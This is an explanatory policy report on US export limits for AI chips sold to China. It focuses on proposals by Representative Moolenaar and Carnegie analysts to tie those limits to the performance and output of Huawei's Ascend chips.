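# Tying US AI chip export limits to the performance of China's best domestic chips

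## How US export limits on AI chips work and what they are measured against

A China-relative limit on chip exports would set the best artificial intelligence (AI) chip that an American company may sell to China according to how good China's own chips are. No such rule is in force. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China using numerical limits that change only when officials revise them. In August 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a limit that would instead follow the performance of Chinese chips. Some analysts have since argued for versions of this idea.

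### The chips and their makers

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. It does many thousands of these multiplications at once. Developers need accelerators for two jobs, training and inference (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Training means running vast amounts of data through a model to set its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers for users.

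Nvidia and AMD, the American companies at the center of the export debate, design chips and leave the manufacturing to others, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. China's leading designer is Huawei, whose Ascend AI chips are made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American and allied export controls keep SMIC from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines. As Khawam points out, China's chip designs are weaker, and its factories also cannot make as many advanced chips as the country's AI companies want.

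### How a license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. Its regulations list these goods by technical specification. If a chip meets a listed specification, anyone who wants to send it to China must first apply to BIS for a license. BIS decides on the application together with other agencies, including the Defense and State Departments. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

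The regulations also set how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve the sale. Under "case-by-case review", officials have no default answer and weigh the buyer, the use and the risks of each sale, but BIS can still refuse every application.

One performance threshold determines whether a chip needs an export license, and another can determine how BIS reviews the application. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall below the licensing threshold. The change that let the much stronger H200 into China in 2026 kept that threshold the same but moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

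### How the law measures a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed adjusted for the size of the numbers that the chip works on. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

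Manufacturers usually publish speeds that already include the factor of 2, so TPP is usually the published speed multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is also roughly 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a company from making a chip look faster or slower by choosing which bit length to quote.

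Since November 2026, BIS has required a license to supply chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to a significant amount of computing power. The threshold is an aggregate TPP (the sum across chips) of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s.

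Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimeters. BIS added it in October 2023, when it revised its original controls (Federal Register, 2023). The National Law Review explains that the measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into something as powerful as a banned large one. Suppose Nvidia cut an H200 into four equal parts. Each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule requires a license based on TPP alone. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 19. The rule also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would cover all four parts.

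Neither measure accounts for memory, which often matters more than arithmetic for inference. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move to and from memory each second. The H200's bandwidth is about 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so it can read a 70-gigabyte model at most 69 times a second. When it serves one user with ordinary methods, it cannot generate words much faster than that, however fast its arithmetic is. The H20 was worth buying, even though its TPP is only about 2,400, because its memory bandwidth is around 4,000 GB/s, not far below the H200's.

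Such speeds depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips packaged beside the processor. China has difficulty making HBM in volume, and the United States controls it separately. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, rules issued in December 2024 require a license to send HBM to China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter, with some exceptions.

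Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips each second. It matters most in training, where developers spread one model over thousands of chips that must keep passing their results to each other. A designer might try to route memory traffic through connections that neither the interconnect nor the memory definition covers, so BIS currently counts any traffic between the processor and memory as memory bandwidth unless it counts as interconnect bandwidth.

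### Three possible reference points

A regulator with these measures in hand still has to decide what the permitted level should depend on.

A fixed limit is a number that stays the same until the government changes it, so exporters can check a chip against it before offering the chip for sale. But as American chips improve, the best chip that may be exported to China falls further behind the best one sold in the United States. Chinese chips may also improve enough to overtake the limit, and buyers in China would then have little reason to buy the American chips it allows.

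A US-relative limit sets how far an exported chip must lag the best American chip, in months or product generations, so it rises at the pace of American progress. A China-relative limit is based on the chips China makes itself, so it rises at the pace of Chinese progress. The two countries seem to be advancing at different speeds, so the choice affects how fast the limit rises as well as where it starts. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary that favors the China-relative approach, cites Huawei's own forecasts, in which its chips improve more slowly than Nvidia's. If those forecasts hold, an exported chip kept at a constant lag behind Nvidia's best would pull further ahead of Huawei's best with every generation.

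The US has changed the basis for its export limits more than once. Before 2022, according to AI Frontiers, policymakers generally sought to keep a lead of one to two generations in key technologies. For instance, when the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, it withheld only a limited set of the newest manufacturing equipment. This policy was relative, but it had no formula for setting the limits.

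In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the earlier policy. He said the United States would now try to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in a handful of basic technologies, including the most capable processors and memory, according to AI Frontiers. That aim sets no limit on how large the lead should be and doesn't specify which chips to block. The Biden administration turned it into a fixed limit, which it tightened over time, and also restricted the equipment China would need to build rival chips.

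The second Trump administration has described the chips it allows to be exported by how far they trail the best American chips. When it approved the H20 in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by saying the H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Later the administration reportedly planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art." Nvidia's fourth-best chip can still be better than anything Huawei makes.

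Whether the H200 falls within an export limit depends on what the limit is measured against. Its TPP is more than three times the 2023 rule's fixed limit of 4,800, so it fails that test. It passes a test relative to US chips, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation has superseded it. It would fail a limit that allowed nothing better than Chinese chips. An April 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers said the H200 had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which the commentary called China's best chip.

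### The H20, the H200 and the rule of January 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would ban sales of the H20 to China, but it reversed itself a few months later. In December 2025 it went further and said it would permit sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, with the US government taking 25 percent. According to Khawam, the reasoning came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into building its own.

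The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into law on January 15, 2026, through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An application to export a chip to China gets case-by-case review if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters must also disclose the chip's interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity and peak power consumption, but the rule doesn't limit any of these.

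The limits are fixed, so the TPP limit of 21,000 does not rise when Nvidia releases a faster chip. BIS also set that limit well above the H200, which could be about a third faster and still qualify. AMD's MI325X is just under the limit, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. According to the AI Frontiers comparison, a chip at the top of the permitted range would have roughly 75 percent more processing power than the Ascend 910C and twice its memory bandwidth.

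The more lenient review comes with several conditions. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which discourages new designs made to fit the limit. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, that the buyer screens its customers, and that the chips are not for military use. The rule also caps shipments to China at half of American sales. An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from each shipment before it leaves. The lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must pass through American territory on their way to China, and the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when they enter the United States.

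The January thresholds still appear to be in force in early December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a large new chip rule issued on November 19, targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Neither its summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the changes mentions withdrawing the H200 policy. The rule does amend the section of the regulations that contains the policy, but the amendment that BIS describes there adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that, shortly after the rule was issued, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were needed on exports of older Nvidia chips to China.

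Sales under the rule started slowly. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 the company said that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, but Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing was holding back permission for large-scale imports, although Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong.

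## The proposals to tie the limit to Chinese chips

The idea of setting the limit by Chinese chips came out of the argument over the H20 in the summer of 2025. On July 15, just after the administration let Nvidia resume sales, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that China would keep buying American chips, Quartz reported. In the same interview, he called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. These two standards can conflict, because Nvidia's fourth-best chip could be one step ahead of Huawei's best or three steps ahead.

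Three days later Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), that people were comparing the H20 with the wrong chips. He argued that export controls exist to keep China's military from developing advanced AI, so the H20 should be compared with chips that Chinese buyers could get at home in meaningful numbers. He said it was far ahead of those chips, especially in memory. He also doubted that a ban would just send customers to Huawei, which by the Commerce Department's estimate could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. He asked the department for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above what China could currently make.

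### The letter of August 2025

Moolenaar set out the full proposal on August 25, in a second letter to Lutnick that the House Select Committee on China (2025) also released. He called it a rolling technical threshold, or RTT. He wanted it to keep China dependent on American hardware, protect American chip companies and limit China's AI capabilities.

These aims conflict because every chip Nvidia sells in China earns money for Nvidia and may keep a Chinese customer from switching to Huawei, but also gives a Chinese AI company more computing power. Moolenaar wrote that selling China even "moderately better" chips than it can make would hurt the American companies that compete with Chinese AI developers. He meant large cloud providers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He proposed letting American chip companies sell chips just good enough to compete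 with Huawei's.

He rejected limits set relative to American chips, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip or one with half the performance of the best. He expected the American lead to grow because controls on chipmaking equipment are holding back Chinese factories. As the lead grows, a fixed US-relative limit allows exports that are further ahead of China's own chips. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best American chip scores 100, the best Chinese chip scores 40, and the United States exports chips at half its own best level. The exported chip scores 50, which is 25 percent better than China's best. If American chips then double to 200 while Chinese chips improve to 60, the exported chip scores 100, which is 67 percent better. With a limit 10 percent above China's best, the exported chip would score 44 at first and 66 later.

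Under the RTT, American companies could sell chips that are "up to a marginal improvement" over the best chip China can make at home "at a commercially relevant scale". The Chinese chip is the reference chip, and the permitted improvement is the margin. Moolenaar did not say in the letter how large a marginal improvement could be. He proposed comparing chips on four measures that BIS already uses, and capping China's aggregate compute, the combined processing power of all its AI chips, at 10 percent of the American total. The same performance limit would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. American buyers would get priority, because Moolenaar feared that Chinese buyers would outbid them.

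### One year under the rule

Moolenaar only sketched the yearly procedure in the letter. In April 2026 he introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress that filled in the details, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. The bill also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but Commerce considers only China's factories when it sets the limit.

Each cycle would start with an assessment of China's chips. In the letter, Moolenaar asked for an annual one that covers how good the chips are and how many China can make, and in which the intelligence agencies have at least medium confidence. Under the bill, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence would have 180 days after it becomes law to publish the measures they intend to use, then 90 days to report to Congress on the quality and quantity of Chinese AI hardware. Their count would include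 chips installed in China and chips that Chinese companies own abroad or can legally rent.

Commerce would use the report to choose the reference chip, which China must make in large volume. It would set the limit at no more than 110 percent of that chip's performance. The first limit would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, and a new one would be due at least every year after that.

A comparison in AI Frontiers puts the H200 about 32 percent ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which implies that the 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000. If the 910C were the reference chip, the limit would be about 13,200, and the H200, at 15,800, would be too fast to sell. If a year later China were mass-producing a chip with a TPP of 15,000, the limit would rise to 16,500 and the H200 would pass on this measure.

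The limit could rise easily, but Commerce could lower it only by telling Congress in writing that a specific national security threat made this necessary. If the agencies overrated Chinese chips one year, the limit would probably stay too high. Yet if no Chinese chip met the volume test in some year, Commerce would have to refuse every application, even though it could hardly lower the limit by 5 percent.

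BIS would then deny licenses for chips above the limit. It could also deny them for chips below it, because the bill does not oblige the secretary to approve any sale. The exporter would also have to meet conditions much like those in the January 2026 rule. A new condition would bar Chinese buyers that rent out computing power from giving the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application.

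For each application, BIS would also have to check China's aggregate compute. The letter capped this at 10 percent of the American total. In the bill, Moolenaar lowered the cap to 5 percent and added a presumption of denial if China exceeds it. The cap could matter more than the performance limit. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States currently has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China, which puts China at about 8 to 11 percent of the American total. That is close to the letter's cap and well over the bill's. If the estimate is right, the bill would require officials to presume denial for every application, however slow the chip.

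### Matching Chinese chips instead of beating them

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the April 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers. Phillips-Robins advised President Biden's commerce secretary on chips and export controls until 2025. They assume that the Trump administration wants to export chips, and ask how it could do so without giving up the American lead in total computing power.

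They are a little stricter than Moolenaar on the quality of each chip. They would allow sales of chips that match "China's latest widely available domestic offerings", with no margin above that. They argue that American designers could still compete with Huawei for Chinese customers at that level, while Chinese developers would not automatically benefit each time American chip design improved. They do not discuss a margin of a few percent, but if a matching chip is enough to compete, a margin would only give China more computing power.

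Like Moolenaar, they would ignore prototypes. Otherwise Huawei could raise the limit on what Chinese companies may import by building a few very fast chips that are too expensive to mass-produce.

They are more generous about quantity. They suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below the present ratio, so that American companies would have room to sell. If the United States had 100 units of computing power and China had 10, a target of 8 to 1 would let China grow to 12.5. Moolenaar's original ratio of 10 to 1 would allow China no growth until the American total rose.

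Phillips-Robins and Tan also criticize the yearly assessment. They write that American spy agencies are not set up to gather this kind of commercial intelligence, and that because BIS would have only one estimate a year, any mistake would affect a whole year of decisions on orders. Chips approved by mistake would stay in use for several years after someone corrected the figure. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make in 2025, which ranged from the administration's 200,000 to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Moolenaar used the lower figure in both of his letters. If the higher one was right, a cap based on his figure would have allowed about 600,000 too many chips.

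This objection has merit, but it also applies to their own plan, because they too need an estimate of Chinese production and do not say how often the government should revise it. They advise officials to decide which mistake would be worse. Officials who mainly fear underestimating China should choose a cautious ratio, and those who mainly fear hurting American companies should allow more sales.

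### What a Chinese buyer would choose

A limit could also be set below the performance of China's best chips. No one seems to have formally proposed this, but a fixed limit can end up below that level as Chinese chips improve.

A Chinese company that can buy as many chips as it likes from either country, and cares only about performance and price, will pay up to about 10 percent more for an American chip that is 10 percent better. The US government takes 25 percent on H200 sales, and if Nvidia passed on a charge like that in full, the American chip would be the worse deal. If the two chips perform equally, the company will buy the cheaper one. If the American chip is worse, Nvidia will have to charge less than Huawei to make the sale.

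Real buyers don't choose on published specifications alone, partly because these can overstate how well Chinese chips work. In his August letter, Moolenaar cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed because of persistent technical problems. A developer with that experience would probably choose an American chip with equal published specifications, and perhaps one with slightly worse specifications.

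Chinese chips are also scarce. In another letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published that December, Moolenaar cited a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing the output of SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer. A company that cannot get enough Huawei chips has to choose between an American chip and no chip, so it would buy the American one under all three versions of the rule. The margin would mostly affect how much computing power each chip provided. It would determine who wins the sale only once China could make enough chips of its own.

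Moolenaar wrote in August that Chinese developers would have no viable alternative to American chips "for the foreseeable future". This weakens his case for a 10 percent margin. If he is right, they would keep buying American chips even if those were no better than Huawei's, and the margin would gain the United States little.

The Chinese government may not let companies buy the chips these proposals would allow. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers. Yet in December 2025 David Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), and Beijing was still holding back large imports in November 2026. The H200 is about a third faster than Huawei's 910C, so if Beijing turns it away, it is unlikely to accept a chip that is only a tenth faster,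 the most Moolenaar would allow.

A limit set below the performance of China's best chips would guarantee that no import was better than what China could already make. Imports could still add to China's total computing power, and during a shortage they might add a lot. But Huawei would have the top of the Chinese market to itself, and sales there would fund its next chip. Such a limit would suit someone who wanted some revenue for American companies but had given up on keeping China's best developers on American hardware.

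A chip can also be behind on one measure and ahead on another. The SAFE Chips Act, a Senate bill, would hold sales to roughly the level of the H20 until 2028. Tom's Hardware gives the H20's speed on 16-bit numbers as 148 trillion operations per second, against 780 trillion for the 910C. But according to the AI Frontiers comparison, the H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, roughly 25 percent higher than the 910C's. A company that trains models would choose the 910C, while one that mainly serves finished models to users might well prefer the H20. If the SCALE Act's 110 percent limit applied to each measure separately, with the 910C as the reference chip, the H20's memory bandwidth would put it over the limit for export.

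### The response, and what Moolenaar has backed since

Neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia appears to have publicly answered the August letter. Early reactions were mixed, according to Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await ‘diffusion rule’ successor* (2025). A technology group praised the idea, while security advocates renewed their calls for a strict ban. One skeptic doubted that the United States could make China dependent in a lasting, easily controlled way when China badly wants to avoid it.

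Commerce did not follow these proposals in its January 2026 H200 rule, but the White House had considered Chinese chips when it made the H200 decision. According to a Bloomberg report that Moolenaar quoted in his December letter, officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of linked Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

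Moolenaar replied that the Huawei system needs more than five times as many chips to get that result. He added that TSMC and two South Korean companies had made the critical parts of the 910C, and that China might not be able to produce it at scale on its own, "or even at all". Both sides were now arguing from China's abilities but came to opposite conclusions about the H200. A China-relative limit would not have settled that dispute, because officials who believed the White House's figures could have used it to justify a much higher limit.

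Moolenaar's proposal has become stricter. In August 2025 he called the 910C China's leading chip in quality and quantity. By April 2026 he had written a bill that would count only chips made inside China, refuse all sales if no such chip met the volume test, and halve the cap on aggregate compute to 5 percent. One of the bill's stated aims is "crowding out" Chinese chipmakers from their home market with American hardware, but that would take many American chips, and the cap would allow very few.

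As of June 2026, the bill had no cosponsors and there had been no action on it since its introduction, according to AIP's bill tracker entry *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026). Moolenaar was still promoting it that month as a "clear export control standard" in a statement published by the House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar* (2026).

He has also backed a bill with better prospects, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which does not depend on the performance of Chinese chips. He was a cosponsor when it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The bill would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington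 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expected Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

In a television interview that November, Moolenaar said that the government had to "differentiate between types of chips", and named Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, as "crown jewels" to protect. He again wanted American companies to have first access, and he urged Congress to put the controls into law. He did not mention the rolling threshold in the excerpts in the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026). He could support both bills without contradiction, since Congress could ban the newest American chips outright and still use the performance of Chinese chips to set the limit for older ones.

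## Deciding which Chinese chip is the reference

In the August letter published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar wanted the limit to follow the most advanced chip that China can produce "domestically at a commercially relevant scale". In December 2026 at least three Huawei chips could fit that description. The Ascend 910C has the highest TPP, but many of its parts came from abroad. The newer 950PR is probably closer to an all-Chinese product, and Huawei planned to make more of it, but it has slower arithmetic and memory. The 950DT combines the 950PR's processor with much faster memory, but Huawei makes fewer of them. To choose among the three, Commerce would have to decide how much of a chip must come from China and how many chips China must make.

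### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

An AI chip's processor consists of one or more pieces of silicon, called dies, and the 910C has two. According to the research group Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

US export controls bar TSMC from making such dies for Huawei. Huawei still got more than 2.9 million of them, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. At two dies per chip, that is enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Chinese companies also stocked up on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis counts 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the controls' announcement and the deadline.

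Analysts disagree about how many 910C dies China has made. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had a lower TPP than the 910C. One explanation he offers is that TSMC made nearly all of the 910C's dies and SMIC few or none. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was on course to make enough dies for a million 910Cs in 2025. A teardown cannot settle this, because it shows only where the parts of the chip taken apart came from.

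Whether the 910C should count depends on the purpose of the rule, and Moolenaar wanted the rule to serve two purposes. One was to let Nvidia compete with whatever Chinese companies can buy at home, in which case the origin of the parts hardly matters. The other was to give China nothing much better than it could make alone, and a chip with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory is the wrong reference for that.

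A limit based on the two 950 chips would be a third lower than one based on the 910C. The 950 chips have a TPP of about 8,000, so a limit 10 percent above them would be 8,800, compared with 13,200 for the 910C. The SCALE Act makes it difficult for Commerce to lower a limit, so if Commerce chose the 910C in the first year, the limit would probably stay at that level after Huawei ran out of foreign parts.

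The 950PR has a better claim to be Chinese. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make far more of its dies, and thinks its memory is a slower, cheaper type that the Chinese company CXMT could supply. Part of the evidence for the memory type is a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei designs the memory for its 950 chips itself but has given few details of how it is made, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

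The 950DT needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or something equally fast. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Chinese companies could supply enough of this memory for about 240,000 of these chips, and smugglers enough for another 80,000. If that is right, a quarter of 950DTs would contain smuggled memory and fail a strict test of origin.

Huawei's next chip may rely on foreign parts even more. In November 2026 The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that its coming flagship, the 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. US rules bar both companies from selling this memory to China (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Huawei has said that each generation will double the computing power of the last, which would give the 960DT a TPP of about 16,000. If Commerce looked only at where the processor came from, smuggled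 memory would have helped raise the US export limit to about 17,600, and the H200's TPP would fall within it.

### When a chip counts, and how many are enough

Some chips never get past the sample stage. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would soon have samples of an Ascend 910D, which it hoped would outperform Nvidia's H100. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so if Commerce had used the 910D as the reference, it would have had to allow H200 exports on that measure. The roadmap that Epoch AI describes skips the 910D, going from the 910C to the 950.

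The 950PR did reach production. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, carried a report in March 2026 that Huawei had sent customers samples in January, would begin mass production in April and would ship in full volume in the second half of the year. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the chips in 2026. Epoch AI puts the start of mass production in the first quarter. The 950PR could therefore have qualified in January, in spring or in the second half of the year, depending on whether the test is samples, mass production or full-volume shipping. With one update a year, that difference could decide which year's limit a chip affects.

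Launch dates are no safer a guide. In September Huawei said it would launch the 960DT, the training version of the 960, in the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). That moved the launch forward by three quarters (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). At the same event, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up. Commerce would do better to count the chips Huawei shipped in the previous twelve months. The limit would then lag the market slightly, but Huawei could not raise it just by announcing a chip.

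Moolenaar did not say in the letter how many chips count as a commercially relevant scale. By Epoch AI's figures for 2026, only the 950PR would meet a threshold of 500,000 chips made from Chinese parts, while the 950DT would also meet a threshold of 200,000. The two have the same TPP, but the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth, 4,000 GB/s compared with 1,600. With a 10 percent margin, the bandwidth limit would be 4,400 GB/s if the 950DT is the reference and 1,760 GB/s if the 950PR is. Nvidia's H20, at about 4,000 GB/s, would be within the first limit but at more than double the second.

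Phillips-Robins and Tan would use China's latest "widely available" chips, a similar-sounding standard that could be much stricter in a shortage. The 910C had sold out in China by August 2026 (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). The next month Huawei postponed selling its chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). In November a Maybank analyst said that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). If "widely available" means that an ordinary company can get a chip within a few months of ordering it, perhaps none of Huawei's best chips qualifies.

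### Large systems and smaller rivals

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack. The White House considered the CloudMatrix 384 in its H200 decision, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*.

One argument for judging China by its systems of linked chips is that developers train models on them. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, told the ChinaTalk podcast in *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that government analysts had assumed China could link its chips without losing any performance.

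A system of linked chips makes a poor reference for a limit on single chips. Its theoretical performance grows with every chip added, so Huawei could raise the American limit without improving its chips. Its next system was due to link 8,192 of them. Chinese buyers can also link H200s into systems. Large systems also use many scarce chips. Even on production assumptions that McGuire considers very aggressive, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

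The systems are also hard to assess from outside. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but AsiaOne reports that the company gave no breakdown. According to Epoch AI, Huawei does not publish the figures needed to judge how fast distant chips in its largest systems can exchange data. Moolenaar's list of measures already includes each chip's interconnect speed, which captures some of Huawei's advantage without treating a linked system as a single chip.

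Moolenaar's wording doesn't limit the reference to Huawei, so a chip from its rival Cambricon could become the reference if it were faster than Huawei's best. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, a third of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei. But Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon, like Huawei, needs SMIC's wafers and scarce HBM. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also want Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028. Adding up the companies' targets would therefore count some wafers and memory twice.

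### How many chips Huawei makes

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ by several times, partly because they count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited a forecast from people who know Huawei's plans of up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies already in storage. Each 910C needs two dies, so that would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs.

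| Source | Date | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | Up to 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | Not published |
| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | September 2025 | 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | Model of die and memory supplies, including foreign stockpiles |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 | Huawei's stored dies and its own yield estimates |
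| McGuire | December 2025 | 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026 | High end of the public estimates he cites, plus assumed growth |
| White House officials, in Tom's Hardware | December 2025 | "A few million" 910Cs in 2026 | Not published |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 | Adds up the chips that each source of memory could support |

The gap between the Commerce and SemiAnalysis estimates is smaller than it looks. Moolenaar described the Commerce figure as what Huawei could make "indigenously", while SemiAnalysis included TSMC dies and Korean memory. When Patel and colleagues counted only Chinese HBM, they expected enough for just 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They still called the Commerce figure of 200,000 badly wrong, because they thought SMIC could make far more dies than that.

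Even specialists mix these numbers up. McGuire wrote that SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but that range is close to its forecast for 2026 with Chinese memory. He also described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same figure three months earlier.

Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful for a China-relative limit because it separates the chips by model and by source of memory. It divides its total of 1.5 million chips into 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. But the 950PR figure, half of the total, is the number Huawei reportedly planned to ship, and Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for the growth of China's HBM production. It also calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. The Wall Street Journal's figure for 2026 is also 1.5 million, but that is the number Huawei expected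 to ship, so it supports Epoch AI's estimate less than it seems to.

The White House forecast looks much too high. If "a few million" means at least two million, officials expected more than four times as many 910Cs in 2026 as Epoch AI does.

### What holds production back

The equipment that SMIC cannot buy includes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers. SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC to roughly the 5-nanometer generation until at least the end of the decade. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

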